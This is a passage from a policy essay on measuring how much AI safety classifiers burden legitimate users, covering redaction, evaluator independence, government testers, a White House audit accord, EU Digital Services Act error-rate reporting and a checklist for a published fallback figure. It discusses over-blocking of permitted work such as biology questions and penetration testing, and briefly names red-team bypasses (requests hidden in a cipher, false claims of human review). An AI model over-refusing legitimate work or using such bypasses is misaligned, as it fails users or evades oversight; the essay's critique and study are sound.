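There is less reason to redact a study of how much safeguards reduce helpfulness. Knowing the share of nurses who get a flag wouldn't help anyone train a better model. Some classifier scores and thresholds should stay private, because attackers could use them to find what gets through. Before the trial, the two sides could list the results that Anthropic may criticise but not redact, including the number of sessions, the flag rate and the loss per flag in each field, with their intervals.

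Money and continued access can also influence an evaluator. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) state that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. The same post announces "employee-like access" for METR and names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. SecureBio wrote the BioTIER benchmark, so it could probably judge whether a flagged biology request was legitimate.

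### Government testers and the new auditors

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already test Anthropic's safeguards. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave them early versions of its classifiers, models with every level of protection from none to full, detailed content policies and live classifier scores. Anthropic had therefore already given outsiders much of the access they would need for a trial of how much safeguards reduce helpfulness.

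The testers used it to look for ways past the safeguards. The findings Anthropic describes are all weaknesses, such as harmful requests hidden in a cipher or false claims that a human had reviewed the text. None concerns legitimate requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has the same focus. Its five steps run from stating what a safeguard must prevent to deciding whether the evidence is sufficient, and none covers the safeguard's effect on other users, so a developer could pass all five with a classifier that blocked every question about biology.

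These methods would need little change to measure the burden on legitimate users. In the evaluation that Clymer and colleagues outline, a red team (people paid to get past the safeguards) tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer plots how many requests each member gets answered against the time spent. The same plot for nurses or security engineers with legitimate requests would show how much the safeguard slows them down. Comparing the two plots would also show whether a stricter setting slows attackers more than it slows everyone else. A regulator that presses a company to tighten a safeguard, as happened with Fable 5 in June, ought to know how much the change will burden legitimate users, even though governments may see the second plot as the developers' business, since a company that annoys its customers loses them anyway.

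The auditors due at the end of 2026 could fill some of this gap. On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their safety controls work. These controls monitor what models can do and guard against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Mascellino's account of the terms doesn't mention legitimate users.

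The accord also calls for an internal team to check that controls are operating as intended. Anthropic has written that it intends to allow debugging and the patching of known flaws, so an auditor could reasonably count false positives on those tasks as a fault in the control. Deliberate blocks on legitimate work, such as penetration testing, would still pass the audit.

Whether any auditor takes this view will probably depend on the contract, and the schedule leaves little time to negotiate one. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no date for the audits. The January standards are the more promising place for a rule on helpfulness cost. If they required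 companies to log flags by field and keep a dated record of every change, later auditors would have records to examine.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that audits can achieve much yet, because AI companies don't make standardised, verifiable claims. Her subject is the risk that people lose control of AI, for which no settled measurements exist. Claims about how much safeguards reduce helpfulness are just as loose, since nobody can audit a figure given as a share of "sessions" if the company hasn't defined a session. These claims are much easier to fix, though, because researchers have known for decades how to measure hours, finished tasks and repairs. A company could make an auditable claim as soon as it chose to.

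### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires something similar of online platforms. Article 15 obliges all but the smallest to publish a report at least once a year on how they moderate content. If a platform uses automated tools, the report must state their purpose and give indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate. It must also give the number of complaints about moderation decisions and how often the platform reversed those decisions. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year, break down the accuracy indicators by language, and pay for a yearly independent audit.

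The breakdown by language is a good model for AI safeguards, because a classifier may work well for lawyers and badly for biologists, just as a moderation tool may work well in English and badly in Maltese.

Article 15 doesn't define the error rate, and different definitions can change it several-fold. Suppose an automated tool removes 1,000 posts, 300 of them by mistake. Only 60 of the 300 authors complain, and the platform restores 50 posts. An error rate based on successful complaints would be 5%, while a careful review of a random sample would give about 30%. An AI developer that counted only the flags that users successfully disputed would understate its mistakes in the same way.

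The Act was not written for chatbots. It defines content moderation as action against content that users provide, which fits a block on a prompt better than a block on a model's answer. A rule for AI safeguards that copied Article 15 would also leave out the loss per flag. Still, the Act shows that companies can publish error rates for automated systems without disclosing how to evade those systems.

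### A checklist for published figures

Until trials of this kind exist, readers have to judge the figures that companies choose to publish. The questions below apply to any such figure, and the answers are for Anthropic's launch figure that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback.

| Question | Answer for the launch figure |
|---|---|
| What is it a share of? | Sessions, which Anthropic didn't define |
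| Whose work does it cover, and when? | Early use before general release, with no dates |
| Which safeguard and version? | Fallbacks of all kinds, under the launch settings |
| Does it separate mistakes, deliberate blocks and real misuse? | No |
| What happened to the work after a flag? | Not reported |
| What is the comparison without the safeguard? | None |
| Does it include people who stopped using the model or never started? | No |
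| Is there a breakdown by field and by user? | No |
| How uncertain is it? | No sample size or interval |
| Who measured it, and could anyone check? | Anthropic, and outsiders could not |
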